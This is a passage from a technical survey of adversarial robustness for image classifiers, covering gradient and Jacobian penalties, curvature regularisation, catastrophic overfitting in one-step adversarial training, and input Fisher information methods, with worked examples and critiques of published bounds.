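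Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then checked whether the two methods behave alike in practice. They trained many copies of one CIFAR-10 network with gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and PGD training at different strengths. Gradient penalties and training on the matching one-step attacks produced almost the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. Across all the methods, the average gradient norm nearly determined how vulnerable a network was. However, the attacks in this experiment changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255. The usual test radius is 8/255, about six times larger, and a linear approximation is much less accurate at that distance.

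The same experiment showed that the choice between ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties hardly mattered once the weights were rescaled, because the two norms of the gradient stayed nearly proportional. A network trained against one kind of perturbation therefore gained protection against the other. The theory doesn't guarantee this transfer, which would fail if training concentrated the gradient in a few pixels and so changed the ratio of the two norms.

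Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the earlier argument that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates, d. That argument assumes weights of a fixed size, but standard initialisation scales them by 1/√d, so the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows as √d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, so the norm at the start of training would be about 7 times larger. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, the √d growth persisted after training. Stronger regularisation reduced this growth and eventually removed it, with some loss of accuracy.

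### Loss gradient, logit Jacobian or largest gradient

The loss gradient captures only part of a classifier's sensitivity. Finlay and colleagues point out that, by the chain rule,

g = Jᵀ(p − y)

where J is the Jacobian of the logits, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. The penalty therefore measures the Jacobian in a single direction, p − y, and that vector is almost zero when the classifier is confident and right. In the logistic example, multiplying both weights by 10 reduces ‖g‖₁ from 0.547 to less than 0.00001, although the decision boundary does not move (this is one form of gradient masking).

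A penalty on J itself does not shrink with confidence. Jakubovitz and Giryes proposed such a penalty as a defence in 2018, and *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) developed a version that takes little compute. Both use the squared Frobenius norm of J, the sum of the squared gradient norms of all the logits. Since the length of p − y is at most √2, the ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient is at most √2 times the Frobenius norm of J. A small Jacobian therefore implies a small loss gradient, but the converse does not hold.

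On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues' penalty reduced the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on test images from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy stayed at about 99%. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, reduced it only to 4.6. Unlike Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz penalty, the Frobenius penalty also applies to slopes that all logits share.

The penalty's effect also depends on whether the Jacobian is that of the logits or the probabilities. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) found somewhat higher accuracy with the logits when training on 2,000 MNIST images. A penalty on the Jacobian of the probabilities shrinks as the softmax saturates, much like the penalty on the loss gradient.

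Most of these penalties are averages, so a few images with very large gradients can have little effect on them. Squaring the norm gives these images more weight. If two images have gradient norms of 0.1 and 10, the second contributes 100 times as much to an unsquared penalty and 10,000 times as much to a squared one. Finlay and colleagues added a term that penalises only the largest gradient norm in each training batch, and used it alongside one-step adversarial training.

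The largest loss gradient over the CIFAR-10 test images fell from 85.2 to 9.2 with both terms and an added layer that limits the logits. Finlay and colleagues call the extra term Lipschitz regularisation, although the largest sampled gradient is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

### Computing the penalties

Double backpropagation takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and compute the loss.
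2. Differentiate backwards to the input to obtain g, and keep a record of this calculation.
3. Add the chosen norm of g to the loss.
4. Differentiate the sum backwards to the weights, through both earlier calculations.

In the logistic example, ‖g‖₁ equals (1 − p)(|w₁| + |w₂|). Its derivative with respect to w₁ is 0.182 − 0.447 = −0.265. The first term is positive because a larger w₁ makes the score steeper, and the second is negative because a larger w₁ also makes the classifier more confident at this input. The derivative with respect to w₂ is −0.406. A gradient-descent step of 0.1 on the penalty alone changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.027, −0.959). This step lowers ‖g‖₁ to 0.524 and, although it increases w₁, improves robustness in this case by raising the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary from 0.5 to 0.518.

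Etmann warns that the choice of activation function can strongly affect this kind of training. For example, the slope of ReLU is either 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the weights does not change it except exactly at the switching point. The derivatives in step 4 therefore contain no information about units that are about to switch.

The exact Jacobian penalty needs one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this with random projections. They draw a random vector v of length 1 with one entry for each of the K classes, differentiate the single number v · z with respect to the input, and multiply the squared norm of the result by K. The average over all v is exactly the squared Frobenius norm. (One formula in their paper omits the factor K, but their algorithm includes it.)

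For example, let J have the rows (2, −1) and (0, 1), so the squared Frobenius norm is 6. The vector v = (1, 0) gives an estimate of 10, and v = (0, 1) gives 2. Both estimates are far off, but the errors tend to cancel over a batch of images. With batches of 100, Hoffman and colleagues found almost no difference between one projection per image and the exact calculation. With the penalty, training took about 1.3 times as long on a small MNIST network and up to twice as long on a larger CIFAR-10 network.

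The random vector can also go on the input side. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes an estimator that draws a Gaussian vector u with one entry per pixel and averages ‖Ju‖² over several draws. Forward-mode differentiation computes Ju during a forward pass, without a backward pass to the input. Training on this estimate still requires derivatives with respect to the weights.

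Finite differences replace the derivative with two values of the loss. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, first compute g and divide it by its length to obtain a direction d. They then treat d as a constant and use

‖g‖₂² ≈ ((loss(x + hd) − loss(x)) / h)²

with h = 0.01. For the ℓ1 norm, d is the sign of the gradient divided by √N, where N is the number of input coordinates, so the formula approximates ‖g‖₁²/N. An ordinary backward pass can differentiate the right-hand side with respect to the weights.

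Finlay and Oberman found this about 50% faster than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 networks. Training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with five to six times for adversarial training with seven attack steps. For ImageNet, they report a 50% increase in training time in their introduction, but their measured times, 20.3 hours without the penalty and 32.6 to 33.9 hours with it, show an increase of 61–67%.

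The finite difference only approximates the slope. In the logistic example, the slope is 0.547, but moving each input by 0.1 in the attack direction gives 0.619, and moving each by 0.01 gives 0.554. Both estimates are too high because the loss curves upwards. Finlay and Oberman regard this error as useful, since minimising the finite difference also discourages upward curvature. However, downward curvature makes the finite difference smaller, so training can also reduce the penalty by bending the loss back down between x and x + hd. For h = 0.01 this would take a very sharp bend, but this effect becomes important for larger steps.

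### What the linear approximation leaves out

The neglected part of the loss has a simple bound when the loss is smooth. Measure perturbations in ℓ2, and suppose no second derivative of the loss exceeds κ in any direction, at any point within ε of x. Then

loss(x + δ) ≤ loss(x) + ε‖g‖₂ + ½κε²

for every δ of length at most ε. The gradient penalty reduces the middle term only. Along some direction, for example, the loss might be 0.2 + 150t² at distance t. Its slope at the image is zero, so the penalty vanishes, but at t = 0.1 the loss is 1.7. The curvature term accounts for the whole increase, since κ is 300 and ½ · 300 · 0.1² = 1.5.

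Lyu and colleagues included a second-order term but approximated the matrix of second derivatives by ggᵀ, which depends only on the gradient g. For the logistic classifier, this understates the curvature. The exact matrix is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, where w is the weight vector, while the approximation gives (1 − p)²wwᵀ. At the example input, the approximation is 4.5 times too small, and the error grows as p approaches 1.

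For ReLU networks the formula has a more basic problem. The slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite κ covers a region that contains such a jump. Finlay and Oberman therefore bound the remainder directly. They define ω(ε) as the largest value of

loss(x + v) − loss(x) − g · v

over all images x and all perturbations v of norm at most ε. If the classifier is right whenever its loss is below a threshold T, then no perturbation of norm less than ε can cause an error, provided that

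loss(x) + ε‖g‖∗ + ω(ε) ≤ T

The proof is one line because the left-hand side is an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the ball. Another version does not use the gradient at x, and its certified distance is (T − loss(x)) divided by the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

The logistic example shows how much the remainder matters. With the cross-entropy loss, we can take T = log 2 ≈ 0.693, because a lower loss means that the true class has a probability above one half. The gap between T and the loss at x is 0.492. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) suggests dividing such a gap by the gradient norm to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The ℓ1 norm of this loss's gradient never exceeds 3, and the loss's second derivative with respect to the score never exceeds ¼, so ω(ε) is at most ½ ·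 ¼ · (3ε)² = 1.125ε².

| Calculation | ℓ∞ distance | Valid lower bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap divided by the gradient norm at x | 0.90 | no |
| Gap divided by the Lipschitz constant of the loss | 0.16 | yes |
| Gradient norm at x and the bound on ω | 0.46 | yes |
| Exact distance to the boundary | 0.50 | – |

Ignoring the remainder gives a distance almost twice the true one, while including it gives a valid bound that is much closer to the true distance than the Lipschitz bound is. The result also depends on the loss. For their bounds, Finlay and Oberman use the highest rival output minus the true class's output, with T = 0. In this example, that loss is linear when applied to the raw score, so ω is zero and the bound is exactly 0.5.

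Deep networks have no such formula for ω. Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling images and perturbations, recording the largest remainder in each batch and fitting a statistical distribution for extreme values. They acknowledge that the estimate is a heuristic and fails on some test images. For one regularised CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the estimated upper bound on the error rate was 55.3%, but attacks raised the error rate to 58.7%. The theorem is correct, but a certificate would require a proven upper bound on ω.

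Finlay and Oberman also explain why many implementations square the gradient norm. If an attacker pays a cost of ‖v‖²/(2δ) for a perturbation v, instead of facing a fixed limit, the worst case is at most

loss(x) + (λ/2)‖g‖∗², with λ = δ/(1 − δκ)

Here δ sets how much a perturbation's size counts against the attacker, and the formula requires δκ < 1. A fixed limit on the perturbation's size instead leads to a penalty on the unsquared gradient norm. The required λ increases with the curvature κ, and once δκ reaches 1, no gradient penalty of this form bounds the attacker's gain. In practice the trainer chooses λ without knowing κ, so the bound does not apply to the trained network.

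### Penalising curvature and non-linearity

Several methods also penalise the remainder, since it can undo the benefit of a small gradient. CURE, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes a short step in the direction of the input gradient's sign and penalises the squared length of the difference between the gradients before and after the step. For a small step, this measures the curvature in the direction of an FGSM attack.

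Local linearity regularisation, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches the whole ball for the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst. It penalises the absolute error at that perturbation and the change in loss that the gradient predicts for it. This error plays the role of ω(ε) for one image, and the same argument bounds the loss within the ball. But the search uses a few steps of gradient ascent, so the error it finds may be smaller than the true maximum, which the bound requires.

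GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced in 2020, penalises only changes in the gradient's direction. It picks a random point x + η in the ball and adds

1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))

to the loss, where the cosine is that of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

The three methods give different results on the logistic classifier. Its input gradients are all multiples of the same weight vector and, for a fixed label, point the same way, so the GradAlign penalty is zero. The gradients differ in length, though, so the other two measures are not zero. With a step of 0.1 per input, the squared gradient difference in CURE is 0.012, and the largest linearisation error within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is 0.007. Because GradAlign does not depend on the size of the gradient, it cannot replace a gradient penalty or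 adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion designed it as an addition to one-step adversarial training.

### The sudden collapse of one-step adversarial training

One-step adversarial training sometimes fails abruptly, a problem that Wong, Rice and Kolter described in 2020 and called catastrophic overfitting. Within about one pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack used for training stays high or even rises. Mądry and colleagues had already seen networks that resisted FGSM but not PGD.

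The finite-difference formula helps to explain how this can happen. An unsquared gradient penalty of weight ε, computed by a finite difference with step h in the attack direction d, gives the training loss

loss(x) + ε · (loss(x + hd) − loss(x)) / h

If h equals ε, this is exactly loss(x + εd), the loss that FGSM training minimises. So FGSM training is a gradient penalty with the largest finite-difference step the threat model allows, and it uses only one point on the edge of the ball.

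Suppose the loss at distance t along the attack direction is 0.2 + 400t(0.1 − t), and ε = 0.1. The loss rises to 1.2 at half a step, which corresponds to a probability of 0.30 for the true class. At the full step it is back to 0.2, the same as on the clean image, so FGSM training does not penalise the bend. The slope at the image is 40, so an exact gradient penalty of weight 0.1 would be 4, which would discourage the bend. PGD takes smaller steps and can find the peak.

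Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point in the ball prevented the collapse in their main CIFAR-10 setting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the collapse still occurred at larger radii, and argued that the random start helps mainly by making the average perturbation smaller. In their experiments, gradients at nearby points stopped pointing in similar directions when the collapse happened. Adding GradAlign kept the gradients aligned and prevented the collapse at radii where a random start was not enough. This is better evidence than the correlation alone because it shows what happens when training enforces local linearity, but it does not show that misalignment starts every collapse.

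These remedies reduce the speed advantage of one-step training. GradAlign and CURE both differentiate input gradients with respect to the weights, so they need double backpropagation again. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026), explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower. The paper proposes larger learning rates as an alternative that needs less computation, and proves that they lead to lower input curvature under certain assumptions, including a smooth loss and training that is close to convergence. Its experiments tested the stability of explanations, such as maps of the pixels that influenced a prediction, so they don't show whether larger learning rates would keep the predictions themselves stable under attack.

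### What a small average gradient proves about a new input

A small average gradient norm over the training images does not guarantee a small norm at each one. If the average over 10,000 images is 0.5, as many as 100 of them could have a norm of 50. The average is an even weaker guide to images outside the training set. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as training continued, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and that this gap grew with the input dimension. Anyone who uses gradient norms to judge robustness should therefore measure them on images not used in training.

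One backward pass gives the gradient at a single new image if its label is known, so there is no need to rely on an average. But that gradient does not bound the remainder, because a smooth function can have zero gradient at any finite list of points and rise steeply just beside each one. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019), which penalises the ℓ1 norm of each output's gradient, likewise notes that double backpropagation constrains the network only very near the training examples.

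A small average gradient on training points does not prove that a particular new prediction is stable. Certifying that prediction from the gradient at the new image requires a proven bound on how much the gradient can change within the ball of allowed perturbations, and neither the penalty nor its final training value provides one. The average can still help predict robustness across many images, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results at small radii indicate, but attacks at the radius of interest are needed to test that prediction.

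## What does Fisher information add?

Researchers have based attacks, detectors, training penalties and a robustness score on the input Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to small changes in the image.

### The image as the parameter

In statistics, Fisher information measures how strongly the probabilities of the possible outcomes depend on a parameter. Machine-learning papers usually take the network's weights as the parameter, so their Fisher matrix describes how a small change in the weights alters the predictions. Work on adversarial examples keeps the weights fixed and treats the image as the parameter. If the network assigns probabilities p_1, …, p_K to the classes at image x, the matrix is

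F(x) = Σ_k p_k (∇ₓ log p_k)(∇ₓ log p_k)ᵀ

The vector ∇ₓ log p_k is the negative of the input gradient the loss would have if k were the correct label. F therefore averages over all possible labels, weighted by the network's probabilities.

For a logistic classifier with weights w, the input Fisher matrix is p(1 − p)wwᵀ and the weight Fisher matrix is p(1 − p)xxᵀ. The classifier in the previous section had w = (2, −1) and gave p = 0.818 at x = (1, 0.5). At that point, the largest eigenvalue is 0.746 for the input matrix and 0.186 for the weight matrix, so measuring one matrix gives little information about the other.

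### Deriving the local approximation

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Between the predictions at x and at x + δ, it is

KL = Σ_k p_k(x) · [log p_k(x) − log p_k(x + δ)]

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, approximate it for small δ as follows:

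1. Expand log p_k(x + δ) to second order in δ.
2. The first-order terms add up to zero. Each p_k∇log p_k equals ∇p_k, and the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients cancel.
3. The second derivatives of log p_k, multiplied by p_k, equal the second derivatives of p_k minus p_k(∇log p_k)(∇log p_k)ᵀ. The second derivatives of the probabilities also cancel, which leaves only F.

The result is

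KL ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ

Among perturbations of a fixed ℓ2 length, one along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, maximises this expression. Locally, this direction changes the predicted distribution fastest.

In the logistic example, a step of length 0.1 along w gives an approximate divergence of 0.0037. The exact value is 0.0039 towards the decision boundary and 0.0036 away from it. A step of 0.67 reaches the boundary, where the approximation gives 0.168 and the exact value is 0.218. The approximation is the same for δ and −δ, although only one of them leads towards an error.

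### Comparison with the Jacobian

By the chain rule, ∇ₓ log p_k = Jᵀ(e_k − p), where J is the Jacobian of the logits and e_k has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this into the definition gives

F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Zhang, Li and colleagues describe this as a variance. If one draws a class k at random with probability p_k, F is the covariance matrix of the gradient of logit k. A covariance can also be written in terms of pairs, which gives

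F = ½ Σ_j Σ_k p_j p_k (∇z_j − ∇z_k)(∇z_j − ∇z_k)ᵀ

F therefore depends only on differences between logit gradients, as does Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz penalty. If all classes have the same predicted probability at an image, the trace of F there is half the penalty. For the logits 100x + 1 and 100x, the squared spectral norm of the Jacobian is 20,000, but F is zero because the class probabilities don't change with x.

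F also differs from the Jacobian J in that it depends on the probabilities. The logistic example corresponds to two logits, s/2 and −s/2, where s is the score. The squared spectral norm of J is 2.5 at every input. The largest eigenvalue of F is 5p(1 − p), which is 1.25 at the decision boundary and 0.746 at the example input. It approaches zero as the classifier becomes confident, regardless of the distance to the boundary.

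In a ReLU network, F is also exactly the matrix of second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image, as long as no unit switches on or off. This holds for any label because the logits are then linear in the image. The second-order term ½δᵀFδ therefore supplies part of what the gradient penalty leaves out. In the logistic example at ε = 0.5, the linear estimate of the worst-case loss was 0.475 and the exact value was 0.693. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.643. This correction does not include the changes in slope where units switch.

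The locally worst direction need not lead to the nearest adversarial example, even for a linear classifier. Take the three logits z_1 = 0, z_2 = x_1 − 1 and z_3 = 8x_2 − 6 at the point (0, 0), where the probabilities are about 0.730, 0.268 and 0.002. The largest eigenvalue of F is 0.197, and its eigenvector points nearly along x_1. The input reaches the decision boundary with class 2 after moving 1 along x_1, but it reaches the boundary with class 3 after moving only 0.75 along x_2. F gives x_2 less weight because class 3 has such a low probability at (0, 0).

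### Computing the largest eigenvalue

F has one row and one column per input coordinate, or about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Most of its eigenvalues are zero. The inner matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ is K × K and maps the vector of ones to p − p = 0, so neither it nor F can have rank above K − 1. With ten classes, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are nonzero.

Zhao and colleagues find the largest one by power iteration without ever storing F:

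1. For each class k, compute the input gradient g_k of the loss for that label.
2. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
3. Replace v with Σ_k p_k(g_k · v)g_k, which equals Fv, and rescale it to length 1.
4. Repeat step 3 until v settles. The eigenvalue is then Σ_k p_k(g_k · v)².

Stopping power iteration early underestimates the eigenvalue, as it does for a layer's spectral norm. On CIFAR-10, power iteration took 0.28 seconds, compared with 1.49 seconds for a full eigendecomposition. On ImageNet, the full decomposition was infeasible and power iteration took about 48 seconds. Sampling labels from the predicted distribution, with about a fifth as many samples as there are classes, reduced the ImageNet time to 3.2 seconds.

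The K × K matrix whose (j, k) entry is √(p_j p_k) · (g_j · g_k) has the same nonzero eigenvalues as F, so one can also work with it instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that decomposing this matrix directly was fastest for 10 classes, but with 10,000 classes it took 30 seconds on random test data, compared with 1.4 seconds for power iteration.

Random directions are a poor way to find adversarial examples, because only a few directions change the output much and nearly all random ones miss them. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, point out that Gaussian noise changes the output in proportion to the average eigenvalue, and the worst perturbation in proportion to the largest. With nine nonzero eigenvalues out of 3,072, the average is at most 0.3% of the largest.

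This makes it hard to estimate λ_max for a network whose gradients are unavailable. Zhang, Li and colleagues approximate slopes along random directions from pairs of network outputs and take the largest. For a network classifying medical images, they obtained 0.0056 this way and 5.95 with gradients, so the estimate was about a thousand times too low. For CIFAR-100, it was about 230 times too low.

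### An attack and a detector

Zhao and colleagues used the top eigenvector to build the one-step spectral attack (OSSA). It moves the image a fixed ℓ2 distance along this eigenvector and chooses the sign that raises the loss. For two classes, the eigenvector is parallel to the loss gradient, so the attack is the same as a single ℓ2 gradient step. With more classes the two can differ, because F combines the gradients for all labels. The other eigenvectors with large eigenvalues give further attack directions, which the gradient method does not provide.

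They used binary search to find the smallest perturbation along an eigenvector that fooled the network, and report that the network was easier to fool along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues. Based on this, they built a detector, a second classifier that uses the eigenvalues at an input to decide whether the input is adversarial. They report that it distinguished clean images from those produced by many of the strongest attacks of the time.

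An attacker who knows about the detector is harder to catch. Zhao and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's finding that attackers could get past several earlier detectors by changing the function the attack optimises. A white-box attacker can use the same gradients that the eigenvalues are computed from, so they could also search for misclassified inputs whose eigenvalues look ordinary.

### Two Fisher penalties with opposite effects

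A natural defence would add λ_max(F) to the training loss. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information*, set out to do this but ended up with a different penalty. They considered F too large to handle, since an image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels gives a matrix with a million rows. They therefore replaced it with the Fisher matrix of the softmax outputs, which has only K rows, and then replaced that matrix's largest eigenvalue with its trace. The final penalty is

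μ · (1/p_1 + … + 1/p_K)

where μ sets its weight. The trace does bound the largest eigenvalue of the small matrix, but not that of F, because the replacement dropped the Jacobian that connects the two. The penalty contains no derivative with respect to the image and is smallest when all classes are equally likely.

With two classes, the sum equals 1/(p(1 − p)) and λ_max(F) equals ‖w‖₂² · p(1 − p), so for fixed weights one rises when the other falls. In the logistic example, moving from p = 0.818 to the decision boundary lowers the sum from 6.7 to 4 but raises λ_max from 0.746 to 1.25. Training can still reduce F if it lowers confidence by shrinking the weights, but the penalty does not require it to do so.

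Shen and colleagues tested the penalty on standard convolutional networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and report that it made attacks less successful without reducing accuracy. They compare its effect to label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly uncertain answers. That comparison describes the penalty better than its derivation does, and a benefit from the penalty is not evidence that suppressing λ_max(F) works.

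The trace of F equals Σ_k p_k‖g_k‖₂², the average squared gradient norm over labels drawn from the network's predictions. A trainer could estimate it by drawing one such label per image and using ordinary double backpropagation, so the large size of F was not a good reason to drop the Jacobian.

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, keep the derivative. The information bottleneck is a method for learning a random feature T of an image X that preserves information about the label Y but discards other information about X. They add a term for robustness and minimise

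−I(T;Y) + γ · I(T;X) + β · Φ(T|X)

Here I denotes mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Φ is the trace of the input Fisher matrix of T, averaged over images. A larger β makes the feature less sensitive to the image but may make it less useful for predicting the label.

Two special cases show what Φ penalises. If T is a linear map A of the image plus standard Gaussian noise, Φ is the squared Frobenius norm of A, which is the Jacobian penalty of the previous section. If T is a yes-or-no feature from a logistic model, Φ is the average of ‖w‖₂² · p(1 − p). As Pensia and colleagues note, this favours small weights and more confident predictions, whereas Shen and colleagues' penalty favours less confident ones.

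Applying an invertible transformation to T leaves Φ unchanged, but rescaling the image changes it. Pensia and colleagues consider this sensitivity to scale an advantage, because compressing the data along one direction makes a fixed-size perturbation in that direction more harmful. They also prove that a bound on Φ limits I(T;X), so a robust feature must be compressed. They report greater robustness in experiments on synthetic and real data.

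### Fisher-Rao distance

The quadratic formula holds only for small changes. The Fisher-Rao distance can also compare distributions that are further apart. It is the length of the shortest path between them, calculated by adding up small steps measured with Fisher information. For nearby distributions, the KL divergence is about half the square of this distance.

Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, derive closed formulas for this distance. For two classes, if h and h′ are the scores at the two inputs, it is

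d = 2 · |arctan(exp(h′/2)) − arctan(exp(h/2))|

In the logistic example, the score at x is 1.5, and the distance from the prediction there to a 50/50 prediction is 0.688. The distance between any two predictions is at most π, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit.

The FIRE training method adds λ · d² to the cross-entropy loss, where d is the distance between the predictions on the clean image and on a perturbed one. The perturbed image is the one within the allowed ball that maximises this loss, so FIRE requires an attack at every training step and is a form of adversarial training rather than an alternative to it. It closely resembles TRADES, an earlier variant that uses the KL divergence in place of d².

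Picot and colleagues report up to about 2% higher robust accuracy than with the KL version. Against the best competing methods, they report gains of up to 1% in both clean and robust accuracy, with 20% less training time. For a logistic classifier on Gaussian data, they prove that varying λ can produce every optimal compromise between clean and robust accuracy, and that the competing methods they consider cannot. If λ is too large, the prediction hardly depends on the image.

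### Does adversarial training lower Fisher information?

Terzi and colleagues argue that adversarial training already reduces input Fisher information. Training a network to keep its output stable under the worst perturbation of length ε amounts to limiting the largest KL divergence within that distance. To second order, this divergence is ½ε²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, so the training penalises λ_max. They apply the argument to the network's internal representation and prove that a linear classifier on top of it cannot have a Fisher matrix with a larger trace than the representation's.

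However, they measured Fisher information in the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and found that it fell as the training radius grew. They derive a formula in which less information in the weights means less information about the input, if the other factors stay the same, and warn that the converse may not hold. The experiment is therefore consistent with their claim about inputs but does not test it directly.

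Zhang, Li and colleagues measured λ_max(F) before and after adversarially training a ResNet18 on examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses an optimiser to search for small perturbations. The mean of λ_max over 500 images fell from 2.38 to 0.82, and the attack's success rate fell from 93.6% to 29.6%. This supports Terzi and colleagues' prediction. But the network still had little robustness at the usual test radius of 8/255 in ℓ∞, where 20 steps of PGD fooled it on 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly.

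### A robustness score without attacks

In the same preprint, Zhang, Li and colleagues propose two scores for measuring robustness without running an attack: the mean of λ_max(F) over a set of images and the mean of 1/λ_max(F). A robust network should have a low first score and a high second score. They also give a theoretical ranking of four architectures, from most to least robust: the vision transformer ViT-B-16, then the convolutional networks ResNet18, VGG16 and DenseNet121. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for networks trained on Carlini-Wagner examples, with attack success rates in the last two columns.

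| Network | Predicted rank | Mean λ_max | Mean 1/λ_max | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 3 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B-16 | 1 | 0.61 | 77 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| ResNet18 | 2 | 0.77 | 125 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 4 | 2.18 | 5.2 | 54.6% | 94.8% |

VGG16 was the most robust network by every measure, although the theory ranked it third. The transformer, which the theory ranked first, was the easiest to fool with PGD. Zhang, Li and colleagues say the results largely match their theoretical trend, and they discount the PGD results because they had trained the networks on a different attack. But a score that does not depend on attacks should also predict robustness to attacks not used in training.

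The two scores give conflicting results for ResNet18 and the transformer. The second score is also very unstable because a few images can dominate it. If λ_max is 1 for nine images and 0.000001 for a tenth, the mean of 1/λ_max is about 100,000.

Comparisons across datasets are no more reliable. ResNet18 had a mean λ_max of 1.11 on ImageNet and 5.95 on medical images, which should indicate that the ImageNet network is much more robust, but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 95% of the ImageNet images and 37% of the medical images. PGD succeeded on 100% and 99%, respectively.

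The preprint's correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 are between the Fisher score and a Lipschitz estimate, not attack success. The Lipschitz estimate is the gradient at the image, which is also used to compute F, so a high correlation is unsurprising. Computing the score, λ_max, with gradients on CIFAR-100 also took 3.2 times as long as PGD for ResNet18 and 1.3 times as long for the transformer.

### Errors in the bounds

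The theoretical ranking starts from an upper bound on the spectral norm of F, which is the same as λ_max. The main text of the preprint states it as

‖F‖₂ ≤ max_k p_k(1 − p_k) · ‖J‖₂²

The bound is false as stated. A classifier with the two logits w·x and −w·x is a counterexample at a point where both probabilities are ½. The difference between the logit gradients is 2w, so F = ¼ · (2w)(2w)ᵀ = wwᵀ and the left side is ‖w‖₂². The Jacobian has the rows w and −w, so ‖J‖₂² = 2‖w‖₂², and the right side is ¼ · 2‖w‖₂² = ½‖w‖₂², which is too small by a factor of 2. The version proved in the preprint's appendix includes this factor, and its two sides are equal in this example. The measured scores do not use the bound, so the error does not affect them.

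More seriously, the published ranking does not follow from its formulas without further assumptions about the weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues bound ‖J‖₂ for each architecture by a product over its layers and compare the bounds. If every weight matrix has spectral norm 1, the bounds are 1 for VGG16, 2,048 for ResNet18, about 1.6 × 10⁸ for the transformer and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for DenseNet121. VGG16 would then rank first, and it stays ahead of ResNet18 for any other spectral norm that all the matrices share. Even a correct comparison of these upper bounds would not rank the true values of ‖J‖₂, because product bounds are so loose.

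The transformer formula also assumes that an attention matrix, whose rows each sum to 1, has a spectral norm of 1. The argument in the preprint bounds the matrix's eigenvalues, but the spectral norm is its largest singular value, which can be larger. If each of n tokens attends only to the first token, the norm is √n. ViT-B-16 divides an image into 196 patches, which would give a norm of 14.

### Why F does not certify a radius

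F(x) is a local approximation and gives no certified radius because, like the input gradient, it describes the classifier only at the image itself.

Zhang, Li and colleagues relate F to the certified radius of randomised smoothing, but the relation is wrong. Their upper limit on the average radius grows with √‖F‖₂, so a more sensitive network could have a larger certificate. For a classifier that always gives the same probabilities, F is zero and so the limit would be zero, even though no perturbation changes the prediction. In the derivation, they replace the runner-up class's probability with the original class's probability at a perturbed input, which is a different quantity.

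A certificate would need a bound on F throughout a ball around the image. Suppose √λ_max(F) is at most M at every point within distance R of the image. Then a perturbation δ inside this ball moves the prediction by a Fisher-Rao distance of at most M‖δ‖₂. If the nearest tie between the top two classes is at a Fisher-Rao distance D from the current prediction, no perturbation smaller than min{R, D/M} can change the predicted class. The ratio D/M is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, with the margin measured between distributions.

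In the logistic example, D is 0.688. The largest possible λ_max is 1.25, so M = 1.118 and the certified radius is 0.62, slightly less than the true distance of 0.67. Using λ_max at the image alone would give M = 0.864 and a radius of 0.80, which extends past the decision boundary.

For a deep network, the obvious way to obtain M is from a Lipschitz constant L of the logits, since √λ_max(F) is at most L/√2. For two classes, the resulting radius is never larger than the radius from the ordinary logit margin with the same L.

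## How can a small gradient hide a nearby adversarial example?

A gradient describes a classifier at only one input, so a small gradient can make the estimated distance to the decision boundary too large. It can also stop gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and it makes empirical robust accuracy too high.

### A score that turns steep near the image

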